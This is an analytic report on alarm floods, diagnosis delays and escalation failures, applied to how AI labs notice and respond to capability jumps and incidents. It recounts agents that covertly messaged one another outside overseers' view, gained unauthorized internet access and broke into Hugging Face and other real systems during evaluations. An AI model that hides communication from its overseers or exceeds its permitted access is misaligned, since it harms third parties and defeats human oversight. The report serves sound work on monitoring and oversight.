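Before a 2018 blowout at the Pryor Trust gas well in Oklahoma, the day and night drillers had both switched off the entire alarm system. IOGP suggests they probably did so because it would have produced numerous non-critical alarms in the 14 hours before the blowout. American investigators concluded that most of those alarms would have been unrelated to the blowout and that the system would not have alerted the driller effectively. So the drillers may have lost little by switching it off. The more serious failure was the lack of a useful alarm system. The crew had also skipped most of the manual checks that could have shown gas entering the well.

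### How many alarms one operator can handle

According to Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*, Milford Haven prompted the HSE to look harder at alarm systems and produce guidance. In 1999 EEMUA, an association of companies that use industrial equipment, published limits on alarm rates in its Publication 191, which drew heavily on research for the HSE. Publication 191 remains a standard reference and is now in its fourth edition (EEMUA, *Alarm Systems*, November 2024). ISA-18.2, an American standard from the International Society of Automation, uses mostly similar values.

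IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) combines the two sets of limits in guidance for chemical engineers:

| Measure, for one operator's console | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms in ten minutes, steady operation | about 1 | more than 2 |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | more than 20 |
| Share of time in flood | under 1% | more than 2.5% |
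| Alarms active for over 24 hours | under 5 (ISA) or under 10 (EEMUA) | more than 20 |

By the usual definition, an alarm flood begins when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and ends when the rate falls below five in ten minutes. At Milford Haven, each operator's share was 125 in ten minutes, more than twelve times the rate that starts a flood. According to the trade magazine Chemical Engineering, even ten alarms in ten minutes is manageable only for short periods, and only if the alarms are simple.

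Many plants exceed these limits. Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?* reports a survey of 37 consoles that found an average of 2.3 alarms per ten minutes during normal operation. An HSE study found an average of five, and for 95% of its consoles the average monthly peak was between 31 and 50. OE Digital's *Cause for alarm*, an article on offshore platforms, reports that several hundred alarms are quite common in the first ten minutes after an upset. It attributes this partly to the number of alarms that engineers had set up, more than 10,000 on a typical platform. During such a flood, operators effectively abandon the system and acknowledge alarms without looking at them.

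According to Emerson, which sells plant control systems, the limits come largely from what the companies on the standards committees had found workable. The IChemE Safety Centre justifies the target of one alarm in ten minutes by saying that an operator needs about that long to assess a problem, correct it and see the process recover. It also warns that the limits suit large plants with central control rooms and that other industries need to work out their own.

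Researchers at Louisiana State University later tested the limits on a pipeline simulator. Students responded equally fast at one, two, five and ten alarms in ten minutes, but significantly more slowly at 20. Professional operators then worked for an hour with 15 to 30 alarms every ten minutes. They took 19 seconds per alarm at the lowest rate and almost 26 at the highest, when alarms began to queue. They kept up with urgent alarms by spending less time on minor ones. *Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards* (2015) also found that performance changed at 20 alarms in ten minutes, and recommended at most one alarm a minute.

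These results make the official limits look cautious, as Chemical Processing concludes. But the volunteers had no other work, while a real operator also has to run the plant, answer the phone and find out what has gone wrong. Experience helped only when the load was heavy. Professionals and students performed about equally well at ten alarms in ten minutes, but at 20 the professionals were about twice as fast. So a laboratory could not tell from a quiet month how well its staff would cope with a flood of alarms.

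How fast alarms arrive may matter more than what proportion of them are useless. In *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*, Stanton and colleagues had people look for target alarms in a stream that delivered one alarm every 1, 4 or 8 seconds. The speed affected how well people detected the targets, but the proportion of targets (2%, 6% or 10%) did not. This seems to conflict with evidence from baggage and breast screening that people miss more targets when targets are rare, but the study tested a narrow range, and rarity could still have an effect at one target in 1,000 alarms. At Milford Haven, each operator's share was one alarm every 4.8 seconds, well within the range of speeds tested.

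### What operators miss in a simulated flood

Chemical Processing's *Plant Assesses Alarm Displays* describes a trial with more realistic alarm floods, in which the South African company Sasol tested 45 of its console operators in 2007 and 2008. Each operator worked through six simulated upsets lasting 8 to 10 minutes, with an average of 110 alarms in ten minutes. As the alarms came in, the operator had to say where the problem was, which alarms were important and what had gone wrong.

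A typical upset involved only about 30 different alarms, so each went off between three and four times on average. The traditional display listed them in order of arrival, and new ones pushed older ones off the screen faster than people could read them. Operators understood the upset better if they picked one area of the plant, viewed only its alarms and looked for a pattern. The researchers had taught everyone this method, but many operators went back to their old habits.

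Some of these operators believed they were doing better with the old method because they noticed fewer alarms and did not know what they had missed. A laboratory that asked its staff after a flood of alarms whether they had kept up could get similarly confident, wrong answers.

The trial followed a 2006 study in which the same industry consortium found that better alarm settings can make floods much smaller, but still too large for a person to handle. Some floods will still happen after alarm rationalization, a review of whether each alarm is justified, so operators also need a display that shows which alarms belong together.

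### Overload as a queue

A flood of alerts can delay the response to an important one long after new alerts stop arriving. Suppose one person needs 10 minutes for each alert, so can clear 6 an hour. If 25 an hour arrive for two hours, the person clears 12 of the 50 and has 38 waiting. Clearing those takes another 6 hours and 20 minutes, even if no new alerts arrive.

In general, if alerts arrive at a rate of λ an hour and a person clears μ an hour, the backlog after T hours of overload is

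B = (λ − μ) × T,

and clearing it takes B/μ hours once the arrivals stop. If ordinary alerts keep arriving at a rate of λ₀, it takes B/(μ − λ₀) hours. In the example, three ordinary alerts an hour would double the time needed to nearly 13 hours.

How long an alert waits depends on when it arrives. If staff handle alerts in order, one that arrives an hour into the flood has 19 ahead of it and waits more than three hours, and one that arrives at the end waits more than six. Keeping up would have taken five people, because four can clear only 24 alerts an hour.

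Staff can shorten the wait for important alerts by sorting the queue by urgency first. If 25 alerts arrive each hour and a quick look at each takes one minute, sorting takes 25 minutes of every hour and leaves 35 for dealing with them. The backlog grows faster, but an urgent alert may wait minutes instead of hours. This works only if a person can recognize an urgent alert in one minute, which is doubtful when the alert is a surprising test score.

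Even very fast operators could not have kept up with the alarms at Milford Haven. Two people could have handled about 51 of the 275 alarms in 11 minutes at 26 seconds per alarm, the slowest average in the pipeline experiment. They would have needed another 49 minutes for the other 224.

Queues also form when the average load is manageable, because alerts arrive irregularly. If they arrive at random, and the time needed for each varies widely around an average of 10 minutes, a standard result from queueing theory gives the average wait before anyone starts on an alert:

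wait = 10 minutes × ρ / (1 − ρ),

where ρ is the arrival rate divided by the clearing rate, λ/μ.

| Alerts per hour | 3 | 4.5 | 5.4 | 5.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the person's time in use (ρ) | 50% | 75% | 90% | 95% |
| Average wait | 10 min | 30 min | 90 min | 190 min |

If every alert took exactly 10 minutes, the waits would be half as long, but they would still rise steeply as the person's spare time ran out. When staff are busy 90% of the time, a few extra alerts an hour would be enough to overwhelm them, though a manager may think the staffing is efficient.

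The same formula shows a problem with the usual reasoning for the plant limits. If each alarm took 10 minutes of an operator's full attention, a target of one alarm every 10 minutes would leave no spare time, and the queue would grow without limit. Operators can meet the target because much of the 10 minutes is waiting. They can open a valve and deal with something else while the temperature falls. A researcher can also work on another alert while a benchmark reruns, so a laboratory should measure the attention each alert takes separately from the time until its result comes back.

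### Alarm fatigue in hospitals

Alarm floods in plants usually last minutes or hours, but intensive care nurses face many alarms on every shift. *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework* cites about 820 alarms per patient a day, or 34 an hour, with a maximum of 1,503. *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* cites 950 to 987 a day, or about 40 an hour. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* notes that one nurse often looks after several patients, whose alarms may go off at the same time.

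Most of these alarms require no treatment. *Determining Factors of Alarm Fatigue among Nurses in Intensive Care Units*, a Polish pilot study, cites earlier findings that only 5 to 13% of alarms lead to a clinical response, and that responding to alarms takes up 35% of a nurse's working time. It also cites a figure of 150 to 400 alarms per patient per shift that a nurse responds to. If a nurse has one patient and spends 35% of a 12-hour shift responding to alarms, each alarm takes roughly 40 to 100 seconds.

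Estimates of how many hospital alarms are useless vary a lot, partly because researchers count different things. In one study, 71% of alarms were valid and 15% were false. But a valid alarm may still be useless to the nurse if it reports a brief drop in oxygen that ends without treatment. AI researchers should expect the same problem, because an alert can correctly report a rise in a benchmark score for a skill that nobody needs to worry about.

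Alarm fatigue occurs when people hear so many alarms that they become less responsive to them. According to *Alarm Fatigue and Missed Nursing Care*, it leads to slower responses to life-threatening emergencies, and sometimes to no response at all. The evidence on the number of alarms is stronger than the evidence on how much harm the slower responses do. Responding more slowly is also partly reasonable, because a nurse who assumed that every alarm was unimportant would be right about 87 to 95% of the time, and responding to false alarms takes time away from patients. It is dangerous because the alarms for the few real emergencies sound much like the rest.

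A plant operator in an alarm flood may miss an alarm because there is no time to read it, while a nurse with alarm fatigue may have the time but expect the alarm to mean nothing. Extra staff would relieve the operator, but in a hospital they would soon learn to distrust the alarms too. In the hypothetical capability test described earlier, one alert in twelve was real, which is within the nurses' range of 5 to 13%. AI researchers who used such a test could become just as skeptical, even if they received only a few alerts a week.

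### How a capability jump could cause a flood

A single fault in a plant can set off many alarms because its effects spread. *OperAItor* (2026) tests AI agents as operators of a simulated chemical plant with 22 alarms, several of which can go off together when one piece of equipment fails. An agent has to deal with the underlying fault instead of treating each alarm as a separate problem.

A capability jump would probably also set off many alarms on a dashboard at once. Benchmarks overlap in the skills they require, so a model that gets better at planning or at finding its own mistakes will usually score higher on coding, mathematics and hacking tests. This overlap is why one capability index can summarize many benchmarks. Test results also tend to arrive in batches, when a checkpoint has finished the whole suite.

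Suppose a jump raises 60 of a laboratory's 200 metrics by three standard deviations each. If the alert limit is also three standard deviations, about half of the 60 would cross it at the first reading, producing about 30 alerts in one day. Based on the earlier count for 200 charts, the same dashboard would normally produce a false alarm only about once every four days. Staff used to that pace would receive about four months' worth of alerts at once. If the software repeated the readings and alerts daily, they would have about 150 alerts by the end of the working week, all from the same jump.

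If it takes two hours to check an alert properly, which includes rerunning a test and checking whether the model cheated, one person would need 60 hours, or a week and a half of work, to get through the first 30 alerts. At 10 minutes each, they would take five hours, but 10 minutes is barely enough to open the results. By comparison, Anthropic's staff review about 50 flagged transcripts each week, which would take one person just over eight hours at 10 minutes each.

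AI researchers have more time to respond than refinery operators. They can usually leave an alert for an hour without causing an accident, and they can pause a training run while they investigate. The plant limits don't transfer directly, so a laboratory would do better to compare the hours of checking that a jump would create with the hours its staff have available. This comparison matters most just after a jump, when staff may also be eager to start using the new model.

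Staff could save most of those hours by treating the 30 alerts as one event. If the metrics varied independently, five or more false alarms would fall on the same day only about once in 100,000 days, so 30 at once is very unlikely to be chance. Either the model has changed or something the tests share has, such as a grader or a scaffold. A researcher who opens the alerts one at a time and finds a plausible explanation for each could spend days before noticing that they have a common cause.

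## From seeing an alert to understanding it and passing it on

A researcher who works out that 30 alerts have one cause still has to find that cause and then reach someone with the authority to act on it. Either step can fail even when everyone involved has seen the alerts. Nuclear engineers have tried to estimate how long it takes to find the cause. The fullest public record of the second step is OpenAI's account of the weeks before its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, in July 2026.

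### How long a diagnosis takes

Nuclear regulators need to know how often a control room team will fail to understand an emergency in time. Swain and Guttmann (1980), in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, set out a method for estimating this, known as THERP (Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction). They worked at Sandia Laboratories and wrote the draft for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in the year after the accident at Three Mile Island. The final edition of 1983 includes a time-reliability curve, which gives the chance that a team has still not diagnosed an event some minutes after the first compelling sign of it:

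| Minutes since the first compelling sign | Chance of no correct diagnosis |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 20 | 1% |
| 30 | 0.1% |
| 60 | 0.01% |
| 1,500 (about a day) | 0.001% |

Between the 10th and the 30th minute, the chance that a team fails to understand an event falls tenfold every ten minutes. After the first hour, the next tenfold drop takes another day. A team that has not understood the event within an hour has probably settled on a wrong explanation, and extra time helps little while everyone still believes it.

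The curve rests mainly on expert judgment and is less precise than it looks. At one hour, the handbook allows for an error of a factor of 30 either way, so the chance of failure could be anywhere from about 1 in 300,000 to 1 in 300. The handbook's figures for rough screening are five to ten times higher than the curve's, with a 50% chance of failure at ten minutes and 1% at thirty. The NRC now says that many conventional methods of this kind lack a strong basis in data, and that the uncertainty is sometimes large enough to affect its decisions. Two analysts can also divide the same action into different tasks and arrive at different probabilities.

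Real accidents also suggest that time helps much less when the evidence is wrong. At Milford Haven, the control system showed a closed valve as open. The operators there had more than five hours, and those at Three Mile Island had several, so the curve would put their chance of failure below 1 in 10,000. Two famous accidents can't refute the curve, because upsets that operators diagnose quickly rarely get written up.

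AI researchers will usually be slower than the curve suggests, because a surprising test score is rarely compelling evidence of anything. The model may have cheated, the grader may be faulty, someone may have changed the scaffold, or the answers may have leaked into the training data. Staff tend to diagnose a real capability jump last, even though it matters most, because they have to rule out these four explanations first. If each takes four hours to check, they could find a faulty grader in the first four hours but would need 16 hours, or two working days, to conclude that the jump is real.

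### The Hugging Face incident, day by day

In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's agents began leaving messages for one another in an internal service meant only to supply them with software packages. Many of the agents involved later were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit software flaws. OpenAI's technical report on the incident records what staff saw and when. Each gap in this table is measured from the event in the row above, and the gap before the July 19 alert is measured from the first day of the intrusion.

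| Date (2026) | Event | Days since previous event |
|---|---|---|
| May 12 | An agent leaves the first message | |
| About May 26 | An internal team sees an agent using the message board, and some unauthorized internet access | 14 |
| June 27 | A security tool flags suspicious activity in the research network; on-call staff let the evaluation continue | 32 |
| July 4 | Heavy agent activity makes the service fail | 7 |
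| July 5 | Responders open a security incident | 1 |
| July 7 | Cybersecurity evaluations resume | 2 |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems | 4 |
| July 19 | A security tool raises an alert, and staff start to stop the runs | 8 |
| July 20 | OpenAI links its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion | 1 |

Sixty-nine days passed between the first message and the link with Hugging Face. A team noticed the behavior after 14 days, so about 80% of the delay came after someone at OpenAI had seen what the agents were doing. The team noticed it 46 days before the intrusion, and the decision to let the evaluation run came 14 days before the intrusion.

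The delay was nine days when measured from the intrusion itself, and OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents only after comparing evidence with Hugging Face. Hugging Face announced the attack on July 16, and the next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether its data had been affected. Willison (2026) writes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI's investigators had found some Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked the company to revoke them. Hugging Face replied that it had already done so because the attacker had used them. OpenAI's report adds that Hugging Face's investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server.

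### Signals that staff saw but did not escalate

On June 27, the on-call staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym evaluation and found that its agents were using a message board and moving through the network, but they advised that nobody needed to stop the run. The leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know that the message board existed or why it mattered, although staff had known about the board for almost six weeks.

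OpenAI does not explain the staff's reasoning, but one likely reason is that models in ExploitGym are supposed to attack software, so suspicious traffic from it can look like the test working as intended. The agents' behavior also wasn't clearly any one department's responsibility. A security engineer might treat it as a matter for the researchers who ran the evaluation, and a researcher might treat it as a curiosity or a bug. OpenAI says that new agent behavior does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident.

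The response on July 5 was fast. Responders opened the incident at 19:50 and had a rebuilt service online by 01:16, less than five and a half hours later. They blocked a known weakness, and the rebuild happened to erase the messages too. But they had diagnosed only a compromised server. The larger problem was a group of agents that looked for ways to reach each other and the internet. Evaluations resumed on July 7, and the agents were online again just after midnight on July 8. A quick repair based on an incomplete diagnosis may have made matters worse, because it gave staff a reason to think the problem was over.

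OpenAI also had records in which staff could have seen the behavior growing, but nobody had charted them. When OpenAI later searched the reasoning of agents in one of the training runs behind the main model, it found that the more serious kinds of unauthorized communication had risen sharply during training, and that attempts to probe the surrounding systems had also increased.

OpenAI accepts in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that weak escalation contributed to the incident and that it should have responded sooner to some early signals. It has since written clearer rules about who must respond and who can stop a run. Under one of these rules, staff must pause activity if they cannot dismiss a severe alert within 30 minutes. OpenAI also found that its current monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the intrusion.

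Outsiders cannot yet check why the warnings went no further. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, investigated the incident independently and identified some 1,200 agents that had sent about 70,000 messages. But *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) notes that OpenAI asked the two organizations to examine only July 7 to 13, which leaves out the team's observation in May, the alert in June and the response on July 5. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports a similar case from earlier in the year, in which OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki as a message board. OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters reported it.

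### How far the incident applies to capability jumps

In the incident, agents began behaving differently during training and evaluation. No benchmark score jumped, and nobody overlooked a capability measurement. The incident therefore cannot show how quickly OpenAI would recognize a capability jump, but it does test the later stages, in which many of the same people would have to understand a strange result and pass it on.

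A capability jump might be easier to escalate, because AI companies have written policies for test results that cross a threshold and staff responsible for applying them. No such policy covered agents that left notes in a software library. But staff at OpenAI had two security alerts, a crashed service and a public announcement from the victim to prompt them. A researcher who sees a surprising score may have only the score, and colleagues may be pleased with it.

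The case also comes from a biased sample. If an on-call engineer at another company stopped a similar run in June, there was no attack and no published technical report. We cannot estimate from one incident how often warnings fail to reach decision makers, but it shows that a warning can fail three times in six weeks at a well-funded laboratory, and not always with the same people involved.

### Incidents that nobody had seen

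On July 23, two days after OpenAI's public disclosure, Anthropic began searching its own cybersecurity evaluations for similar behavior. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that staff reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude had gained unauthorized access to outside organizations' real systems. These six runs made up three incidents, the earliest from April.

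The prompts had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that had built the test environments. Neither company had noticed, nor had the two affected organizations that Anthropic managed to reach.

Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the day it started to look, and it had identified the three incidents by the next day. The evidence had been in its records for about three to four months. Nearly all of the delay came before anyone asked the right question, so a better escalation rule would not have shortened it.

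Anthropic later said that its first search had missed a set of transcripts, which it found in August while preparing material for METR. Those transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January, which brought the total to seven runs. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automatic first pass selected 9.2 million of them, about 2%, and Claude reviewed those without finding any other case as serious. A person who spent one minute on each of the 9.2 million would need more than 75 years of full-time work, so people need a great deal of help from machines to do this kind of search.

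Understanding the incidents took longer than finding them. On July 30 Anthropic described them as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' values, since Claude had repeatedly written that its targets were simulated. About six weeks later, in September, Anthropic revised that diagnosis after editing the transcripts and rerunning the models from various points. It now thought that Claude's reasoning had been biased toward concluding that the targets were simulated, despite considerable evidence against it, and that Anthropic should not have relied so heavily on what Claude said it believed. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the correction, but a laboratory that had to decide within a day whether to pause a model would have had only the first diagnosis.

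Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that Meta has also disclosed that its models attacked real systems during testing. Three laboratories were affected in one year, so the gap between what their records contained and what their staff knew was probably not unique to one company.

### The ironies of automation

Diagnosis depends on people who know how the work normally goes, and automation can erode that knowledge. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. She argued that designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave the operator with the rest, which tends to be the hardest part. The operator also has to take over when the automation fails, using skills they haven't practiced since the work was automated.

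Bainbridge pointed out that the first operators of an automated plant often cope well because they used to run it by hand, which their successors never did. She also noted that when a computer makes decisions faster and from more data than a person can handle, the person cannot check them one by one and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

AI research in 2026 resembles the first generation of automated plants that Bainbridge described. Many of the people who supervise agents learned to write training code and debug failed runs themselves, so they may still sense when a result is odd, but they are losing practice. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who says he barely looks at raw code anymore. An Anthropic employee describes days when everything breaks and the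 reason is a mystery.

The people who made these remarks may be unusually worried, but there is also some experimental evidence. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomized experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers learned a new programming library with or without AI. Those who used AI understood the concepts less well, were worse at reading and debugging code, and on average did not finish significantly faster. An expert who already knows the code, unlike these learners, may lose much less by using AI, at least for a few years.

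### Less review for each line of code

Bodkin and colleagues also measured how much attention people pay to new code in open-source AI projects. They examined 2,135 code repositories from 224 organizations and compared early 2024, before coding agents were common, with the nine months to June 2026. They analyzed individual pull requests, which are proposed changes that other developers can review before the changes become part of the project.

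By the end, regular contributors were submitting a median of 183% more code, and human reviewers did not keep up. Their comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of the early 2024 rate for pull requests with traces of AI use, and to 46% for those without. The pull requests without traces probably also include a good deal of AI-written code, because many developers leave no trace of the tools they use.

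Reviewers seem to be commenting at least as much as before, but they have roughly three times as much code to comment on, which may be why the rate fell. If a typical contributor submits 2.83 times as much code and each line gets 46% as many comments, the total number of comments rises by about 30%. For contributors who use AI, whose median increase in code was 202%, the total rises by only 9%. This rough calculation mixes medians with pooled averages, so the exact percentages mean little.

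The share of pull requests that receive any human review fell mainly among accounts that use automation to submit hundreds of pull requests a quarter. People reviewed about half of these accounts' submissions in early 2024 and under 30% by 2026, or about 40% counting only repositories that were active throughout. The share stayed near 80% for pull requests without traces of AI. For those with traces, it was typically about eight percentage points lower, but this gap vanished when the researchers gave each contributor equal weight.

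Comments are a weak measure of understanding, because a reviewer can read a change carefully and have nothing to say, and cleaner code needs fewer comments. Some of the discussion may also have moved to chat or to an AI reviewer. Open-source projects differ from the private code of a leading laboratory, where staff have stronger reasons to know what their colleagues have merged but also more agents to supervise. Still, this evidence suggests a wider oversight gap.

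### Testing whether people understand their own work

Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits so that a loss of understanding does not go unnoticed. An independent auditor chooses a piece of research, such as an experiment or a change to a training recipe, and asks the people responsible to explain it. The meeting resembles a thesis defense and lasts at most about 90 minutes. Contributors may use software to find and display their work, but they cannot ask an AI for the answers.

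The auditors prepare in secret and give short notice, so nobody has time to cram. They expect the team to understand thoroughly how the work is designed, how the code behaves and why the main decisions were made. They also expect the team to know the findings and analysis well, including what anomalies appeared and what was done about them. No one person has to know everything, as long as someone in the group can answer each important question. The team doesn't have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since nobody in the field can.

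A team that fails has to pause any release that depends on the work, including internal releases, until it can show that it understands what it built. After repeated failures, the responsible unit would lose its permission to release anything. The team can appeal, but the restrictions usually remain while a review board considers the case.

The auditors would examine only a sample. If a share f of all contributions would fail, and the auditors choose n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one failure is

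1 − (1 − f)^n.

If the failure rate is 25%, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure, but if the rate is 5%, it takes 90 audits to reach the same chance. Detecting a failure is much easier than measuring how common failures are. One failure in 17 audits is compatible with a true rate from under 1% to nearly 30%, so a laboratory would need several quarters of results to tell whether understanding was getting worse.

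### Objections to the audits

Staff time is unlikely to be a major obstacle. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot with 22 audits would take two auditors three months. It would use about 1,000 hours of the auditors' time and 150 hours of the laboratory's, not counting the time needed to set up access and train the auditors. The laboratory would spend about seven hours per audit, which a company running thousands of agents could easily spare.

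Independence is harder to secure because few organizations have the expertise to question a leading laboratory's researchers, and most of them depend on those laboratories for access. An auditor who stops a major release may not be invited back. Competing companies would also be tempted to soften the standard over time. Bodkin and colleagues would like regulators to require audits and prevent companies from choosing their own auditors. Such rules would help a great deal, but they don't exist yet.

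Audits could also make researchers scapegoats for a process that no person can follow. The proposal forbids audits from affecting performance reviews and makes the team, not the individual, responsible for the answers. Researchers might not believe this after an audit had delayed a product, and people who fear the results will rehearse for the audits.

Some researchers doubt that human understanding is necessary, since an AI might review AI-written work better than a tired person could. Bodkin and colleagues answer that nobody has yet shown AI review to be sufficient on its own. This is a good reason to keep people involved for now, though it will weaken if automated reviewers build a strong record. The argument also leaves open how much human understanding is enough, because a team could pass every audit and still misjudge the most important result.

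The on-call staff at OpenAI illustrate the last point. They could have explained quite accurately what the agents were doing on June 27, and they still let the run continue. An audit of that evaluation might have brought the message board to a more senior person's attention, because the auditors would have asked about anomalies. But at two audits a week, they would have been unlikely to pick that evaluation in the 14 days before the intrusion. Audits are better suited to keeping staff able to diagnose problems than to diagnosing a problem in time.

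No laboratory has tried these audits yet. A pilot could show whether two auditors give the same grades and whether the meetings are practical. But if the auditors found no gaps in the researchers' understanding, nobody could tell whether the researchers knew their work well or the auditors had asked the wrong questions.

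## Whether the response can arrive in time

Staff can understand an alert, pass it on promptly and still act too late. Plant engineers guard against this by calculating the process safety time, the time between a failure and the accident that will follow if nobody intervenes. An alarm is useful only if the operator can notice it, find the cause and act early enough for the plant to respond before that time runs out.

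If an alarm sounds when a tank is 90% full and the level rises by one percentage point a minute, the tank will overflow in 10 minutes. The operator takes one minute to notice the alarm, five to find the cause and two to close a valve, and liquid already in the pipe keeps arriving for another three. That makes 11 minutes, so the tank overflows even though the alarm was correct and the operator did nothing wrong. An alarm at 80% would allow 20 minutes but cause more false alarms.

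The equivalent in AI research is the response window. A laboratory can partly control it by deciding who may use a new checkpoint and when. Anthropic, for example, held a 24-hour review before it let staff use Mythos Preview widely. But the window can be short. According to OpenAI, its agents regained access to the internet on July 8 and obtained credentials for Hugging Face's production systems on July 11, so staff had three days to stop them.

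### Adding up the delays

The table below combines the delays from the earlier sections for three cases. The first is a step so large that a single test result reveals it, with an alert in place. The second is the same step without an alert, so someone has to spot the score on a dashboard. The third is a change of pace. The times in the table start when the training program saves the checkpoint or, for a change of pace, when progress speeds up.

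Each cell gives the best, typical and worst time in days. Times marked M come from real work or real incidents. The others are assumed or calculated from assumed inputs.

| Stage | Large step, alert | Large step, no alert | Change of pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting a result that stands out | 1 / 2 / 14 M | 1 / 2 / 14 M | 140 / 182 / 234 |
| Noticing it | 0 / 0 / 3 | 1 / 7 / 210 M | 1 / 7 / 83 |
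| Diagnosis | 1 / 2 / 42 M | 1 / 2 / 42 M | 2 / 14 / 78 M |
| Escalation | 0 / 2 / 54 M | 0 / 2 / 54 M | 0 / 2 / 54 M |
| Action | 0 M / 1 / 15 M | 0 M / 1 / 15 M | 0 M / 1 / 15 M |
| Total | 2 / 7 / 128 | 3 / 14 / 335 | 143 / 206 / 464 |

Most of the measured times come from cases of models misbehaving, because nobody has published comparable records for capability jumps. Rep. Casar's office points out in a letter to Anthropic that the company's April incident went undetected for about three months. The January incident, which Anthropic found later, went undetected for about seven months (210 days). Anthropic revised its diagnosis of these incidents after about six weeks. At OpenAI, the order to stop the runs came 54 days after a team first saw the message board, though staff began stopping them on the day of the final alert.

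The typical times assume that monitors check the dashboard once a week, with a 30% chance of missing the step each time, and that ruling out other explanations takes 16 hours of work. For a change in pace, a signal takes 4.6 months at best and 6.0 months typically, as calculated earlier, and 7.7 months at worst. The worst times for signal, notice and diagnosis add up to 13 months, which is how long METR's assessment took to appear after Anthropic's pace increased.

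Adding up the worst times for each stage exaggerates the risk, since a laboratory would have to be unlucky or careless at every one. But the stages aren't independent. A laboratory that checks its records too rarely may also have unclear rules about whom to tell.

An alert cuts the typical response time to a large step in capability from 14 days to 7. This helps only if the time available to respond is between 7 and 14 days. In July, OpenAI had three days, so a seven-day response would have been too slow. If the harm begins with wider release, even a 14-day response may be fast enough. For example, six weeks passed between the first internal use of Mythos Preview and its release to partners.

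When the pace of progress changes, waiting for the signal takes up 182 of the typical 206 days. An alert could save at most the seven days it takes to notice the result. A laboratory that wants to respond much sooner has to act on weaker evidence or find a less noisy measurement.

### What accrues during the delay

Models keep improving while people work out what has happened. If capability, measured by time horizon, doubles every d days, then during a latency of L days it grows by a factor of

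2^(L/d).

Kinniment and colleagues put the current doubling time at about 3.6 months, or 110 days. The doubling times of 30 and 7 days in this table are hypothetical:

| Latency | Doubling every 110 days | Every 30 days | Every 7 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 1.05 | 1.2 | 2 |
| 140 days | 2.4 | 25 | about 1 million |

The total delay is typically seven days for a large step with an alert, and about 140 days at best for a change of pace. At the current doubling time, a week's delay hardly matters, but in 140 days a time horizon of 27 hours would grow to about 65 hours. A safeguard that staff designed for the first model would then have to work on a considerably stronger one.

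With a 30-day doubling time, the 27 hours would grow to about 690 hours, or 17 working weeks. The factor of a million means tasks that would take one person about 14,000 years. No test could measure tasks that long, and something would almost certainly interrupt the growth first. The figure means only that a 140-day response would be useless at that pace.

By the same formula, if a laboratory wants models to improve by no more than a factor g before it responds, its delay L must be at most d × log₂(g). For a 25% improvement, the longest acceptable delay is 35 days at the current doubling time, just under 10 days if the time horizon doubles every 30 days, and a little over 2 days if it doubles every week.

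These calculations assume smooth progress, but models arrive one at a time, so capabilities may stay the same for a month and then improve greatly. The calculations also assume that the doubling time stays constant during the delay. If it is still falling after a change of pace, the table understates the growth. A time horizon twice as long also does not make a model twice as dangerous.

### How short the window could become

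Whether doubling times could fall to 30 or even 7 days depends on how much AI progress speeds up further AI research. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, warns that AI research by AI could make all the other threats it lists develop very quickly, including biological weapons and sabotage by AI models.

Cotra argues that this could happen soon. Better models make researchers faster, which helps them build even better models. She estimates a tenfold gain in labor, which she compares to a time warp in which a researcher lives through ten days for every day outside. This is a larger gain than turning each researcher into a team of ten, because a team loses much of its time to coordination. If the acceleration compounds, her simplest extrapolation reaches superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within a year.

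Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This supports Cotra's view, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't judge how thorough it was. Mowshowitz also quotes a slower forecast by Benjamin Todd, who extrapolates from Anthropic's automation figures. Todd expects Claude to lead the company's research by mid-2027 and thinks nearly full automation is plausible by the end of that year.

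The main limits are computing power for experiments and diminishing returns, and Cotra's estimate already allows for both. So the dispute is about whether each round of improvement gains more than these limits take away.

The pace of progress depends heavily on the balance between how much faster research becomes and how much more of it each advance requires. As a simplified example, suppose each doubling of the time horizon makes research twice as fast, but the next doubling requires 1.5 times as much research. Each doubling then takes 0.75 times as long as the one before. Starting from 110 days, the doubling time would fall below 30 days after about 11 months and below a week after about 14. If the next doubling required three times as much research, successive doublings would take 110, 165 and 248 days, and progress would slow down.

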